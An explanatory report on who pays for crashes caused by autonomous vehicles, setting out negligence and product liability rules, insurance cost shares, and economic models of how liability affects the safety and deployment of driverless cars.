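# Liability for Crashes by Autonomous Vehicles That Are Safer Than Human Drivers

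## Who pays for a road crash, and the terms needed

An autonomous vehicle, such as a Waymo driverless taxi, drives itself without human supervision, at least in certain conditions. These vehicles still crash sometimes, and courts and insurers then have to decide who pays for the harm. Lawyers and economists disagree about what the rule should be, partly because if the company behind a driverless car pays for more of the harm than a human driver would, the driverless car could cost more to run even though it crashes less. Whether that happens depends on how much human drivers and their insurers pay now, so this section starts with a crash involving only human-driven cars.

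### An ordinary crash between two drivers

Suppose Ann, driving in California, turns left across the path of an oncoming car and seriously injures its driver, Ben. Ben was going a little too fast.

Ben's claim against Ann is in negligence, which makes people liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. According to a National Academies Press survey of the law on driverless vehicles, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it. The claimant must also prove actual damage that would not have happened without the breach and was of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Hardly anyone disputes that drivers owe a duty of care. Ann's failure to give way helps Ben prove the breach, because a jury can treat the violation of a traffic law as negligence in itself.

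Ann's best reply is that Ben was speeding. Under comparative fault, the jury divides the damages among the parties in proportion to their blame. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), a study for the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, puts the average cost of a serious but survivable injury at about $69,000 in medical care and $132,000 in lost work, paid and unpaid. The total is about $200,000, before any sum for pain and suffering. If the jury puts a fifth of the blame on Ben, Ann owes him about $160,000 of that.

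Ben will probably never go before a jury. Only a small percentage of crashes lead to a lawsuit, and a century of cases has made the results predictable enough that some law firms settle car-crash claims in bulk. The legal rule still matters because both sides base their bargaining on what a jury would probably award.

Ann's liability insurer pays first. Forty-nine states and the District of Columbia require drivers to buy liability insurance, according to the Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025); New Hampshire requires only proof that a driver could pay. But the required amounts are small. The California Department of Insurance's *Auto Insurance* (2025) lists minimum limits of $30,000 for one injured person, $60,000 for everyone injured in one crash, and $15,000 for damaged property. If Ann bought the minimum, her insurer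 pays Ben $30,000 for his injuries. She still owes the other $130,000, and a driver who bought the cheapest legal policy is unlikely to have it.

Ben then turns to his own insurance. Underinsured motorist cover, if he bought it, pays some of the shortfall up to its own limit; uninsured motorist cover applies when the other driver has no policy or has fled. His medical payments cover helps pay for treatment regardless of fault, usually up to a low limit. Some states also require "no-fault" cover, which pays a policyholder's own injury costs no matter who caused the crash, typically up to $15,000 to $25,000. For what remains, Ben relies on health insurance, sick leave, public programmes such as Medicaid, and his savings.

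Shortfalls like Ben's are common. The Insurance Research Council's *Uninsured and Underinsured Motorists* reports that 15.4 percent of US drivers were uninsured in 2023, ranging from 5.7 percent in Maine to 28.2 percent in Mississippi. A further 18.0 percent were underinsured, meaning they had a policy but its limit was less than the injury costs.

Blincoe and colleagues estimated, by severity, how much of the harm auto insurance repays. They counted medical costs and lost work, and added up payments from liability, no-fault and uninsured motorist cover.

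| Severity of injury | Medical costs and lost work, per person | Share repaid by auto insurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | $5,400 | 86% |
| Moderate | $45,300 | 69% |
| Serious | $201,000 | 58% |
| Severe | $535,000 | 27% |
| Critical | $796,000 | 18% |
| Fatal | $1,395,000 | 12% |
| All injuries | $30,100 | 42% |

The exact percentages are less certain because they rest on an average policy limit from 1988, scaled up for inflation, and on an old estimate that 55 percent of injured people make a liability claim. Their decline as losses grow is easier to trust, because a fixed limit covers most of a small loss and little of a large one. Premiums have to cover what insurers pay out, so the price of car insurance reflects minor injuries almost in full and deaths hardly at all.

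The economic costs of crashes totaled $340 billion in 2019. Private insurers paid 54 percent, victims 23 percent, and governments 9 percent. The remaining 14 percent fell on others, mainly employers and people stuck in the resulting traffic. The insurers' share includes health insurance, so it overstates what the drivers at fault paid through their premiums. Much of the loss that nobody repaid was lost work. Victims bore about two-thirds of the lost household work and almost a third of the lost earnings.

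The $340 billion leaves out pain, disability and the value of lost life. Blincoe and colleagues put the total with these included at nearly $1.4 trillion, within a range of about $870 billion to $1.8 trillion depending on the value placed on a life. Auto insurers paid roughly $157 billion for injuries and crash damage, which is about 11 percent of the central figure, or 9 to 18 percent across the range. Some of that money came from the victims' own policies.

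### The same crash with software driving

If a driverless taxi had made the same left turn instead of Ann, Ben would have the same injuries but no careless driver to sue. He could instead seek compensation from the manufacturer that built the driving system, the operator that runs the fleet, or the vehicle's owner. With a robotaxi, these are often the same company.

Ben's main claim against the manufacturer is in product liability, which is a manufacturer's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. Lawyers often call this liability strict because, in principle, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Ben still has to show a defect, and US law recognises several kinds.

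A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. John Villasenor's 2014 paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a company that accidentally ships one car with a prototype version of its braking software. The company is liable for the resulting crash, no matter how careful it was. Such claims are rare today, and they would not help Ben if the taxi was running the software its makers intended.

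He would more likely allege a design defect, a fault in the intended design itself. Most states decide these claims mainly by the risk-utility test. In the version that the National Academies Press survey quotes, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Economists would write the comparison as an inequality. Let *B* be the full cost of the alternative design, including any loss of usefulness, and let *H₀* and *H₁* be the expected harm with the actual design and with the alternative. The design is defective if

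*B* < *H₀* − *H₁*.

For a left turn, the alternative might be software that waits for a longer gap in traffic. If waiting would cost the fleet $1 million a year in slower trips and prevent $3 million of crash harm, Ben has a good case. The company might answer that cars that wait longer block junctions and get hit from behind, which raises *H₁* and reduces the benefit. Either way the argument is about engineering, so Ben will need experts, whereas against Ann he needed little more than a witness.

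Some courts instead, or in addition, consider a design defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Few states rely on this test alone. A third kind of claim, for inadequate warnings or instructions, is of little use to Ben because he was in the other car and would not have read the taxi's manual.

Ben can also sue the manufacturer in ordinary negligence. Villasenor imagines a firm that tests automatic brakes only on dry roads but sells them for use in all weather. In design cases the two claims are similar, because a manufacturer that left out a safety measure worth its cost has usually been careless as well. Villasenor notes that the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, an influential summary for judges, ties design defects to foreseeable risks, which makes them closer to negligence than to strict liability.

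The operator is liable for negligence in its own work, such as cleaning the sensors or deciding whether to send cars out in fog. The liability of an owner who only bought the car is less settled and varies by state. The Tennessee Code's *Title 55. Motor and Other Vehicles* leaves existing product liability and common law in place. It also treats the engaged driving system as the driver when a court decides the owner's liability, provided that the system was operating reasonably and in line with the manufacturer's instructions. The Texas Transportation Code's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* treats the owner of the driving system as the operator, but only for compliance with traffic law. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Texas, United States*, a law firm's guide, concludes that an injured person could sue the vehicle's owner and probably the software's creator, and that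 courts will have to clarify the point. Hopper (2025), in *Texas House Bill HB5117*, proposed to settle it by making the system's manufacturer the operator when determining crash liability. The bill might still not have made the manufacturer pay for every crash, since a human operator is liable only for negligence.

If Ben does win, he is much more likely to collect. Smith (2026), in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, found that 38 states have specific rules on liability cover for autonomous vehicles. Nineteen require the same cover as for any other car, which in Texas is $30,000 for one injured person. California requires at least $5 million, more than eighty times the $60,000 that Ann's minimum policy would pay for all the injuries in one crash. A large company also has assets beyond its insurance. Replacing Ann with software therefore makes Ben's case harder to prove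 but gives him a defendant that can pay the whole award.

### Defects, crashes caused and crashes involved

Strict liability means liability for harm caused, even if no one was careless and no product was defective. Product liability is also called strict, but it does not fit this definition because it requires a defect. Much of the confusion in the debate over driverless cars comes from using "strict liability" for both rules, though they lead to very different payments. Three versions of the crash show how the rules differ, assuming that courts judge defects by the risk-utility test.

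| What happened | Liability for defects | Liability for every crash the vehicle causes | Liability for every crash it is in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The taxi turns into Ben's path, and a reasonable redesign would have prevented it | Company pays | Company pays | Company pays |
| The taxi turns into Ben's path, and no reasonable redesign would have prevented it | Company does not pay | Company pays | Company pays |
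| Ben runs a red light and hits the taxi | Company does not pay | Company does not pay | Company pays |

The United States today has liability for defects and for ordinary negligence. Strict liability for every crash is mostly a proposal, or an outcome that people in the industry fear, though several European countries do hold a car's keeper liable without proof of fault. The fear has some basis, because judges and juries can move the boundary between the columns without a new statute. If they began to infer a defect simply because a driverless car turned into someone's path, the company would pay in the second case as well as the first. If they insisted on detailed proof of a better design, the company might not pay even in the first.

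The word "causes" in the middle column also raises a difficulty. In a negligence case, a court can ask whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had taken care. If the rule doesn't consider carelessness, the court can only ask whether the crash would have happened if the taxi had been somewhere else. Ben would not have hit it then, so the taxi counts as a cause regardless of the red light. A rule for crashes the vehicle "causes" therefore needs another test for attributing them, or it will cover every crash the vehicle is in. The obvious test is who would have been to blame if both drivers had been human, but that makes liability depend on fault again.

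### Four choices that liability can affect

People who expect to pay for crashes change what they do beforehand, including how carefully they drive. The prospect of a claim gives Ann a reason to wait for a bigger gap, though insurance weakens that reason, and comparative fault gives Ben a reason to slow down. With an autonomous vehicle, engineers decide how it will turn left when they design and train its software, which does not factor in a possible lawsuit at the junction.

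With an autonomous vehicle, most of the care a human driver would take is replaced by investment in safety, such as better sensors, more testing and quicker updates. A manufacturer that pays for crashes gains from any safety measure that costs less than the payouts it prevents.

Liability can also change the number of miles driven, which economists call the activity level. Even very careful drivers sometimes crash, so more driving means more harm. Negligence does little to limit mileage, because a driver who always takes reasonable care owes nothing, whether they drive 2,000 miles a year or 40,000. A rule that charges for every crash the vehicle causes adds the expected harm to the cost of each mile, so people travel less.

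The remaining choice is which kind of vehicle to use, and the dispute over liability for cars that are safer than human drivers is mainly about this choice. A fleet company makes it when deciding whether to put another thousand driverless taxis into a city, and a passenger makes it when picking between a driverless taxi and one with a driver. Both respond to the difference in price between the two kinds. A liability rule can therefore raise the cost of every car and still steer people towards the safer kind, if it raises the cost of the less safe kind more. A rule that raises the cost of only the safer kind steers people away from it.

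## Why full liability can make a safer car the dearer choice

The victim of a driverless taxi can usually collect a whole award from the company, while the victim of a driver like Ann often collects only part of one. Critics of full liability for autonomous vehicles think this difference could keep safer cars off the road. Their argument has five premises:

1. A mile of autonomous driving causes less harm than a mile of human driving.
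2. The company and its riders together pay a larger share of that harm than a human driver does.
3. The price does not recover the difference, because riders will not pay enough extra for the better protection.
4. Companies therefore put fewer autonomous vehicles on the road, or put them there later.
5. People who would have taken a driverless ride drive themselves instead.

If all five are true, making companies pay for every injury leads to more injuries.

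Before any autonomous vehicle was on sale, the legal scholars Marchant and Lindor (2012) argued in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* that shifting responsibility from drivers to manufacturers could deter firms from developing the cars, even if total crashes fell. They drew on a 1994 report by Randal Ayers about "smart" highways in Virginia and a 2009 report by Nidhi Kalra and colleagues in California.

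The first premise is about average harm rather than the number of crashes. Bryant Walker Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, calculated that replacing 10,000 road deaths with 100,000 minor injuries would save about $86 billion. An autonomous fleet could therefore have more minor crashes than human drivers and still count as much safer. Smith also pointed out that a fair comparison might be with a person whose car has automatic braking and lane warnings, a harder standard to beat than a person in an old car. If the autonomous vehicle is no safer than the car it would replace, a rule that discourages it causes no additional deaths, and the rest of the argument does not apply.

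### When the safer car costs more

Let *h* be the expected crash harm per mile of human driving, and *a* the expected harm per mile of autonomous driving. Let *sH* and *sA* be the two cost shares, meaning the fraction of the harm that each vehicle's maker and user pay between them. Crash costs make the safer vehicle dearer when

*sA* × *a* > *sH* × *h*.

Suppose human driving causes 20 cents of harm per mile and human drivers pay 40 percent of it, or 8 cents. Autonomous driving causes only 10 cents of harm per mile, but the company and its riders pay all of it. They then pay 2 cents more per mile in crash costs than human drivers do, even though each mile switched from human to autonomous driving prevents 10 cents of harm.

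Dividing both sides of the inequality by *sA* × *h* shows that the autonomous vehicle is cheaper only if its harm per mile is less than *sH*/*sA* times a human driver's.

| Share of harm the human side pays | Cut in harm needed if the autonomous side pays all | Cut in harm needed if the autonomous side pays half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 20% |
| 60% | 40% | None |

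The bottom right cell shows the opposite mistake. If human drivers paid for 60 percent of the harm they caused and driverless fleets paid for half, a fleet could cause up to 20 percent more harm per mile than human drivers and still have lower crash costs.

Let *d* be the extra cost per mile of using an autonomous vehicle, excluding crashes but including things like sensors and remote support staff. It can be negative, since the vehicle does not need a paid driver. Society gains from switching a mile to the autonomous vehicle if *d* is less than *h* − *a*, which is 10 cents in the example. The person choosing the vehicle gains only if *d* is less than *sH* × *h* − *sA* × *a*, which is minus 2 cents. If *d* is between minus 2 and 10 cents, people stay with the human-driven car even though society would be better off if they switched.

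That band is 12 cents wide, which is the accident externality of human driving, (1 − *sH*) × *h*, minus that of autonomous driving, (1 − *sA*) × *a*. The second term is zero here because the autonomous side pays all of its accident costs.

People can have too little incentive to switch even when the safer car has lower crash costs. Suppose engineers cut autonomous harm to 4 cents a mile. The autonomous side then pays 4 cents, while the human side still pays 8. Someone who switches saves 4 cents in crash costs but prevents 16 cents of harm, so the saving is still 12 cents less than the harm prevented. A driverless fleet can therefore be smaller than it should be even if it is cheap to run.

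### How much of the harm human drivers pay

No official statistic gives *sH*. Private insurers paid 54 percent of economic costs, but that figure can't be used for *sH* because it includes health insurance and leaves out the three-quarters of the harm that is not economic.

A better starting point is the $157 billion that motor insurers paid. In the sample of policies that Blincoe and colleagues used, which accounted for about a quarter of all premiums, a little over half of the crash payments went to other people under liability cover. The rest paid for policyholders' own cars and injuries. If the split is the same nationally, liability insurance paid roughly $84 billion, or 6 percent of the nearly $1.4 trillion of harm. That share is about 10 percent with their lower value for a life and 5 percent with their higher one. They also estimate that about a tenth of injury payments went to fraudulent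 or inflated claims, so some of this money did not repay real losses.

Six percent is too low for *sH*, however, because drivers also get hurt in the crashes they cause, such as when they hit a tree. Blincoe and colleagues attribute 36 percent of all crash harm to single-vehicle crashes, though these include crashes in which the car hit a pedestrian or a passenger was hurt.

By a rough upper estimate, drivers bear 68 percent of the harm from crashes themselves, and their liability insurance brings the total to about 74 percent. This assumes that all the harm in single-vehicle crashes falls on the drivers, and that half the harm in every other crash falls inside the car at fault. The real share must be lower, because the estimate counts harm borne by pedestrians, passengers, employers and taxpayers as if the driver bore it.

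So the 40 percent in the example is possible, but the data only place *sH* somewhere between 6 and 74 percent. If the autonomous side paid for everything, it would need to cut harm by 94 percent at the bottom of that range and by 26 percent at the top. Most of the range depends on whether people consider their own risk of injury when they choose how to travel. People who do will count more of the harm from driving than people who look only at the insurance bill.

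This accounting misses a kind of harm that the economists Aaron Edlin and Pinar Karaca-Mandic studied in *The Accident Externality from Driving* (2006). Suppose two careful drivers collide at a junction and do $10,000 of damage. The crash would not have happened if either had stayed at home, so each driver's trip added $10,000 to the cost of crashes, but together they pay only $10,000. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic used state insurance data to estimate how costs rise with denser traffic. They found that one more typical driver in California raised other drivers' insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year, while the effect in states with little traffic was small.

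Human drivers in crowded cities therefore probably pay for a smaller share of the harm they add than the national average suggests, and crowded cities are where driverless taxis are most useful. But a driverless taxi takes up road space too, so when it replaces a human-driven car, traffic stays as dense and much of this externality remains. The finding is a better argument for charging every car by the mile in busy places than for favouring driverless ones.

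### How much of the harm the company pays

Marchant and Lindor started from a federal study of 5,471 crashes, in which investigators mainly blamed the driver for 5,096 and the vehicle for only 130. They reasoned that, with no driver to blame, most crashes of an autonomous vehicle will look like failures of the vehicle, and that everyone hurt will sue its manufacturer.

Marchant and Lindor doubted that it would help a manufacturer much in court to show that its vehicle prevents far more crashes than it causes. Under the risk-utility test, the jury compares the car's actual software with slightly different software that would have avoided the crash. An expert can nearly always think of such a change after the event. Its cost will usually look small compared with a death, even though nobody could have picked the change out beforehand from thousands of other possible ones.

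They also gave examples of juries and judges ignoring overall safety. General Motors faced lawsuits in the 1990s over pickup trucks with fuel tanks mounted on the side, outside the frame. The company argued that moving the tank would only exchange one fire risk for another, and that the trucks protected people better overall than most vehicles. One jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages, although an appeal court later overturned the verdict. In cases about all-terrain vehicles, courts have generally refused to let manufacturers show that other pastimes, such as riding snowmobiles, are more dangerous. Psychologists have found that people react especially strongly when a safety device causes harm, a tendency they call betrayal aversion.

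Safer companies can therefore lose lawsuits, but they may not pay for 100 percent of the harm. Smith gathered a decade of cases from a legal database, and those about deaths suggest a lower share.

| Claims over a death in a vehicle crash | Negligence | Product liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases in the database | 2,670 | 230 |
| Verdicts for the defendant | 38% | 64% |
| Median award when the claimant won | $2 million | $5 million |
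| Median public settlement | $400,000 | $700,000 |

Claimants in product liability cases won less often than those in negligence cases but received more when they did. A crude estimate of the expected award, the chance of winning times the median award, is about $1.2 million for negligence and $1.8 million for product liability. Smith used federal figures to put the cost of a death at about $9 million, so even the median winner in a product case recovered only a little over half of that. The cases in the database are also not typical crashes. Product claims need expensive experts, which makes lawyers reluctant to take them for small injuries. If this continued with driverless cars, many people with a broken wrist or a dented door would get nothing unless the company chose to pay.

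Other considerations push the company's share up, such as victims being able to sue someone with money. Until Congress stopped it in 2005, perhaps a dozen states made car rental firms pay for crashes their customers caused. Industry representatives said this cost the firms more than $100 million a year, and Smith thought victims probably could not have collected that money from the drivers.

A company might also have to pay for harm that other people cause. Suppose a human driver runs a stop sign and hits a driverless taxi, injuring its passengers. A careful person driving the taxi would have owed nothing. But Smith suggested that a jury might expect software to notice that the other car was not slowing down and to move out of its way. If the jury found the software defective because it failed to do this, and the other driver had little insurance, the passengers might collect most or all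 of their damages from the manufacturer. *sA*, measured against the harm that the taxi itself causes, could then exceed 100 percent.

The law may also raise the human side's share over time. Once most other cars have automatic braking, a manufacturer that leaves it out could face a claim that the omission was a defect. Carmakers already pay some claims for injuries that a better-built car would have prevented, even when the driver caused the crash. Because the cost share includes what a vehicle's maker pays, both kinds of claim raise *sH* and make human-driven cars more expensive.

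Premise 2 is probably true on average, because a company can pay what a court awards. But the 100 percent in the example assumes strict liability for every crash the vehicle causes, which American manufacturers do not face now.

### Whether riders will pay for better protection

A common reply is that the higher price also buys riders compensation if they are hurt. If a driverless taxi crashes and breaks a passenger's leg, the company compensates the passenger, whereas a person who breaks a leg by driving into a tree has to rely on insurance or savings. Riders should therefore be willing to pay more for the taxi, up to the value of the compensation they can expect.

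The reply is correct within limits that the example can show. Suppose 30 percent of the harm falls on people inside the vehicle and 70 percent on people outside it.

| Illustrative cents per mile | Driving yourself | Driverless ride |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to people in the vehicle | 6 | 3 |
| Harm to people outside it | 14 | 7 |
| Crash costs in the price | 2 | 10 |
| Harm the driver or rider bears without compensation | 6 | 0 |
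| Total cost to the side that chooses | 8 | 10 |

A rider who looks only at prices compares 2 cents with 10, while one who also counts the risk of an uncompensated injury compares 8 with 10. If the company did not have to compensate its riders, it could charge 7 cents, but the riders would then bear 3 cents of harm and the total would still be 10. Liability to riders only shifts that cost from the riders to the company, which recovers it through the price, so in principle it shouldn't deter anyone from choosing the autonomous car.

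The remaining 2 cents come from harm to people outside the vehicle. The company pays them 7 cents a mile, while the human driver does 14 cents of harm to them and pays for only 2. A rider has no selfish reason to pay for a stranger's injuries, so the reply doesn't apply to this part. The reply would be enough if more of the harm fell on people inside the vehicle. If the harm were split evenly between people inside and outside, and the driver's liability cost stayed at 2 cents, driving yourself would cost 12 cents a mile in total and the driverless ride would still cost 10.

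In practice, riders may value the protection at less than it costs. Marchant and Lindor noted that consumers undervalue products that reduce future risks, and concluded that manufacturers could pass on only some of their liability costs. Smith made a similar point about car buyers, who see the higher purchase price immediately but may not weigh it against years of lower insurance premiums.

Some riders also already have cover for lost earnings or medical bills. According to Blincoe and colleagues, sick leave alone replaced more than a quarter of the earnings that injured crash survivors lost in 2019. A passenger with sick pay and health insurance gains less from damages, unless the insurer reclaims its costs from the taxi company and lowers its premiums. Damages for pain are expensive to provide, and hardly anyone buys insurance that pays out for pain, which suggests that many riders would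 rather have a cheaper fare.

These are all reasons to expect some of the difference to remain in the price. They are weaker for companies than for individual riders, because a delivery firm choosing between a van with a driver and a driverless van will add up the whole cost, including insurance.

### A bigger slice of a smaller pie

Smith thought that fears about liability were exaggerated. Companies that make or run autonomous vehicles would bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie", meaning a larger share of a smaller total. The inequality compares that amount with a smaller share of the larger total. In 2017, Smith said that nobody yet knew which was greater, but that the amounts looked affordable.

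The estimate is for a United States in which software drives every vehicle. Without any safety gain, crashes would cause $975 billion of harm a year over 3.15 trillion miles, or about 31 cents a mile. Smith assumed that the industry would pay 54 percent of this, using the share of economic costs that insurers cover, and called the choice "essentially arbitrary". The last column subtracts the average driver's liability premium at the time, about $520 a year.

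| Cut in crash harm | Industry's liability cost per mile | Cost after subtracting today's liability premium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 cents | 12 cents |
| 20% | 13 cents | 9 cents |
| 50% | 8 cents | 4 cents |
| 80% | 3 cents | 1 cent saved |

Because the premium is about 4.6 cents a mile, a driverless car breaks even when it cuts harm by a little over 70 percent. If the industry paid for everything, the car would need to cut harm by about 85 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because the industry's costs include compensation for riders, while the human driver's costs leave out the driver's own injuries and repairs to the driver's own car.

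Smith then compared these amounts with other costs of travel. Since 1990, fuel had cost between 8 and 18 cents a mile, adjusted for inflation, and the changes had little effect on how much Americans drove. As Smith partly conceded, this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because commuters who have to get to work whatever fuel costs can still choose not to take a driverless taxi.

The wages that a driverless taxi saves are better evidence. An ordinary Uber ride in Atlanta cost about $1.13 a mile, of which the driver received about 85 cents. A liability cost of a few cents a mile is small by comparison. It matters more when the alternative is the rider's own car, which cost about 57 cents a mile to own and run and involves no driver's wages to save.

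Taxi firms and delivery companies are also often liable for their drivers' negligence, and they pass the cost on to customers. One large car rental company said in the early 1990s that it spent 8 to 11 percent of its revenue on liability settlements. Liability insurance made up a similar share of the average motorist's cost of owning a car.

In 1993 a report for the Federal Highway Administration predicted that liability would probably keep companies from developing advanced vehicle controls unless Congress limited it. But over the next two decades carmakers sold many driver-assistance systems and invested heavily in automated driving without any special exemption. By 2015 Volvo had promised to accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode, and Google and Daimler had said they would be liable if their technology was at fault. Smith gave these promises little weight because the companies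 were mostly agreeing to be liable when the law made them liable. Smith added that a developer that really needed different rules could show the public a finished car and promise to release it once the rules changed.

Smith concluded that American product liability law is "probably compatible" with the adoption of automated driving, and this is probably right. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers under broadly the same law. But liability costs can slow adoption without preventing it. Smith also recognised that if autonomous rides were already cheaper than driving, they would be cheaper still, and more popular, without the extra liability. The 12-cent band in the example can exist even in a market with thousands of driverless taxis. We can't infer from companies' launches how many more cars they would have launched if human drivers had paid for the harm they do.

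### From higher costs to more crashes

A higher cost per mile can reduce deployment by raising fares. The size of this effect depends on how readily riders change their plans. Economists have studied this by simulating the launch of autonomous cars.

Uncertainty about liability can also cause delay. Smith distinguished exposure, the amount a company will have to pay, from doubt about that amount. A company that knows it will pay 8 cents a mile can add 8 cents to the fare. One that thinks it could owe 3 cents or 30 might set a high price to be safe, or wait for other companies' court cases to show how much it would owe. Its insurer might refuse to cover it. Any of this could happen even if the payouts turned out to be small.

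How a company charges its customers affects how easily it can recover the cost of liability. Smith estimated that if software drove every car and halved crash harm, a manufacturer that sold its cars outright would have to add about $15,000 to the price of each one. The figure is large because 17.5 million new buyers a year would be paying for the crashes of all 260 million vehicles on the road. A taxi service could recover the same money by charging 8 cents a mile, and could adjust the charge as it learned more. Fear of liability is therefore a stronger deterrent to selling driverless cars to families than to running a fleet of driverless taxis.

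Premise 5, that people drive themselves when driverless rides are scarce or expensive, is the weakest premise in some cities, where the alternative may be a bus, a bicycle or no trip. Smith warned that if automation halved the crash rate but doubled the distance people travelled, the number of crashes would stay the same. Likewise, in the example, each autonomous mile causes 10 cents of harm and prevents 20 cents only if it replaces a mile of human driving. If fewer than half of the autonomous miles replace human driving, and the rest replace trips that would have caused almost no crash harm, the fleet increases total harm.

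The extra trips may still be worth taking, and a fleet that pays for all its crashes gives riders a reason to take only the worthwhile ones. If lawmakers instead cut the company's share to 40 percent, to match the human share in the example, the autonomous side would pay 4 cents a mile and the human side 8. The driverless ride would become cheaper, but riders would pay 6 cents a mile too little for every extra trip. The company would also have less reason to make its cars safer. Marchant and Lindor acknowledged this drawback of legal protection.

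Raising the human driver's share to 100 percent would avoid both problems, because crash harm would then add 20 cents a mile to the cost of driving yourself and 10 cents a mile to the cost of a driverless ride. A mileage credit for driverless fleets would correct the choice between the two vehicles without charging human drivers more, but it would also subsidise trips that nobody would otherwise have driven.

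## What formal models say about liability and the launch of safer cars

The cents-per-mile example takes the safety of the autonomous vehicle as given, but liability also affects how much a company spends on safety, when it launches and what it charges. Most formal models of liability for autonomous vehicles explain little about these decisions because they leave out customers. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) assumed that every car was already autonomous, and other economists studied how carefully people drive around a fixed number of autonomous cars. A survey by Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, *When Engineering Meets Economics*, lists only a few models in which people choose between autonomous and conventional cars, two of which deal directly with the safety and spread of autonomous cars.

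### One company deciding when to launch

*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2022) models a single company that can introduce an autonomous car to a market where everyone drives conventional ones. The equations and numbers here come from the paper's 2020 version.

The company starts with no safety knowledge. It can pay for research, which adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, while 7 percent of the stock goes out of date each year. An autonomous car sold when the stock is *S* has 0.12/(0.05 + *S*) crashes a year for the rest of its life, so each unit of knowledge prevents fewer crashes than the one before. The company chooses when to launch and sets the price as a monopolist.

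When an autonomous car crashes, the company pays a fraction β of the damage and the car's owner is liable for the rest. Owners of autonomous and conventional cars pay only part of what they are liable for, and the model assumes that they pay a smaller fraction of larger amounts. When β is 0, today's product liability still applies, and the company is no more liable than the maker of a conventional car.

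Dawid and Muehlheusser fitted the model to the US car market in 2017. They used insurance claims to estimate that each conventional car has 0.074 crashes a year, and they divided the total cost of crashes by the number of damaged vehicles to get about $39,200 of damage per vehicle. Under their formula, an owner who is liable for that amount pays about $22,000, or 56 percent. This percentage is the human side's cost share, and it is consistent with federal crash data. The autonomous side has the same cost share when β is 0 and a larger share than the human side when β is higher.

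The company can start selling once its car is safe enough for the keenest buyer. That person would pay about $1,000 a year more for an autonomous car than for a conventional one, and would also save the $1,600 a year that crashes cost a conventional car's owner. The company can therefore sell the car once the combined crash costs to the company and the owner fall below about $2,600 a year. Each crash costs the two of them $22,000 if β is 0, so the company can launch at 0.12 crashes a year. If β is 1, each crash costs $39,200 and the rate must fall to 0.067 crashes a year.

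Dawid and Muehlheusser followed the company's decisions over time for β of 0, 0.15 and 0.29. Their equations and parameters imply these outcomes, with 0.074 crashes a year as the figure for a conventional car:

| | β = 0 | β = 0.15 | β = 0.29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of crash damage that company and owner pay together | 56% | 66% | 75% |
| Crashes per car per year when the company launches | 0.120 | 0.102 | 0.090 |
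| Crashes per car per year in the long run | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Long-run share of buyers who choose the autonomous car | 16% | 15% | 14% |

More liability makes the car slightly safer in the long run but also reduces sales. The two effects roughly cancel, so the average crash rate across all cars, autonomous and conventional, ends up at about 0.068 a year in each column.

β has larger effects in the early years than later. The company takes about 7.3 years to launch when β is 0.29, and it launches sooner when β is lower. For the first eight years, its safety knowledge is greatest when β is 0 and smallest when β is 0.29. The strictest rule takes 20 years to produce the safest car.

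The delay arises because, before the launch, a higher β mainly lowers the profits the company expects, so it spends less on research. The company has two reasons to invest in safety. Each crash it prevents saves it β times the damage, and buyers will pay more for a car that exposes them to fewer claims. Raising β strengthens the first reason and weakens the second, since owners are then liable for less. But the savings from preventing crashes depend on how many cars the company sells, and before the launch it sells none. Once sales are large, these savings outweigh the effect of lower expected profits, and a higher β leads to more research.

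### Why 0.29 is not an estimate

At a β of 0.29, the company in the model expects to break even on developing the car. Above that, it does no research and never launches. This does not show that American companies will give up on autonomous cars if courts make them pay for more than 29 percent of the damage.

Dawid and Muehlheusser had no data on what safety research costs, so they chose cost parameters that would put a threshold between 0 and 1. They also proved that the company launches even when it bears full liability if research is cheap enough, and never launches, even when β is 0, if research is expensive enough. The model shows why a threshold can exist, but not where it is or whether real companies are near it.

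Their recommendation also calls for some caution. They added up the benefits to buyers, subtracted the costs of production, research and crashes, and found that the total was highest with β at 0, even though the first cars on sale would then crash 62 percent more often than conventional ones. The benefits of an earlier launch and larger sales outweighed the extra crashes. They also tested a rule under which owners pay what they can and the company pays some fraction of the remainder, and the best fraction was again zero.

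One reason is that a monopolist already charges too much and sells too few cars, so a rule that raises the price makes that problem worse. Another is that, in this part of the model, lawmakers can change only what the autonomous car's company pays. Owners of conventional cars still pay for 56 percent of the harm they cause, so a higher β always shifts the choice towards the conventional car. Even with β at 0, the company spends much less on safety than would be best for society.

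### A standard that the company can meet

Dawid and Muehlheusser then replaced β with a negligence rule, under which the company pays for all the damage done by cars that fall short of a stated safety level and none of the damage done by cars that meet it.

This changes the timing of research. A company just short of the standard increases its research spending until it gets there, because its liability will then drop from full to zero. Under strict liability, it would have limited its spending in the early years. Once it meets the standard, it behaves as if β were 0, so for ordinary standards the rule has no effect on long-run safety. A stricter standard postpones the launch, but if it is stricter than about 0.067 crashes a year, the company launches before meeting it and pays for every crash until its cars comply.

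The best standard in the model was about 0.085 crashes a year, which gave a better result than any value of β. It is stricter than the 0.12 at which the company would launch with no liability, but laxer than the 0.074 of a conventional car. This standard would therefore allow cars that crash about 15 percent more often than the ones they replace. That result follows from the assumptions that some buyers value having an autonomous car at $1,000 a year, that this benefit can be weighed against other people's injuries, and that early sales give the company a reason to keep improving the car. Someone who thinks a buyer's convenience can't make up for injuries to other people will want a stricter standard.

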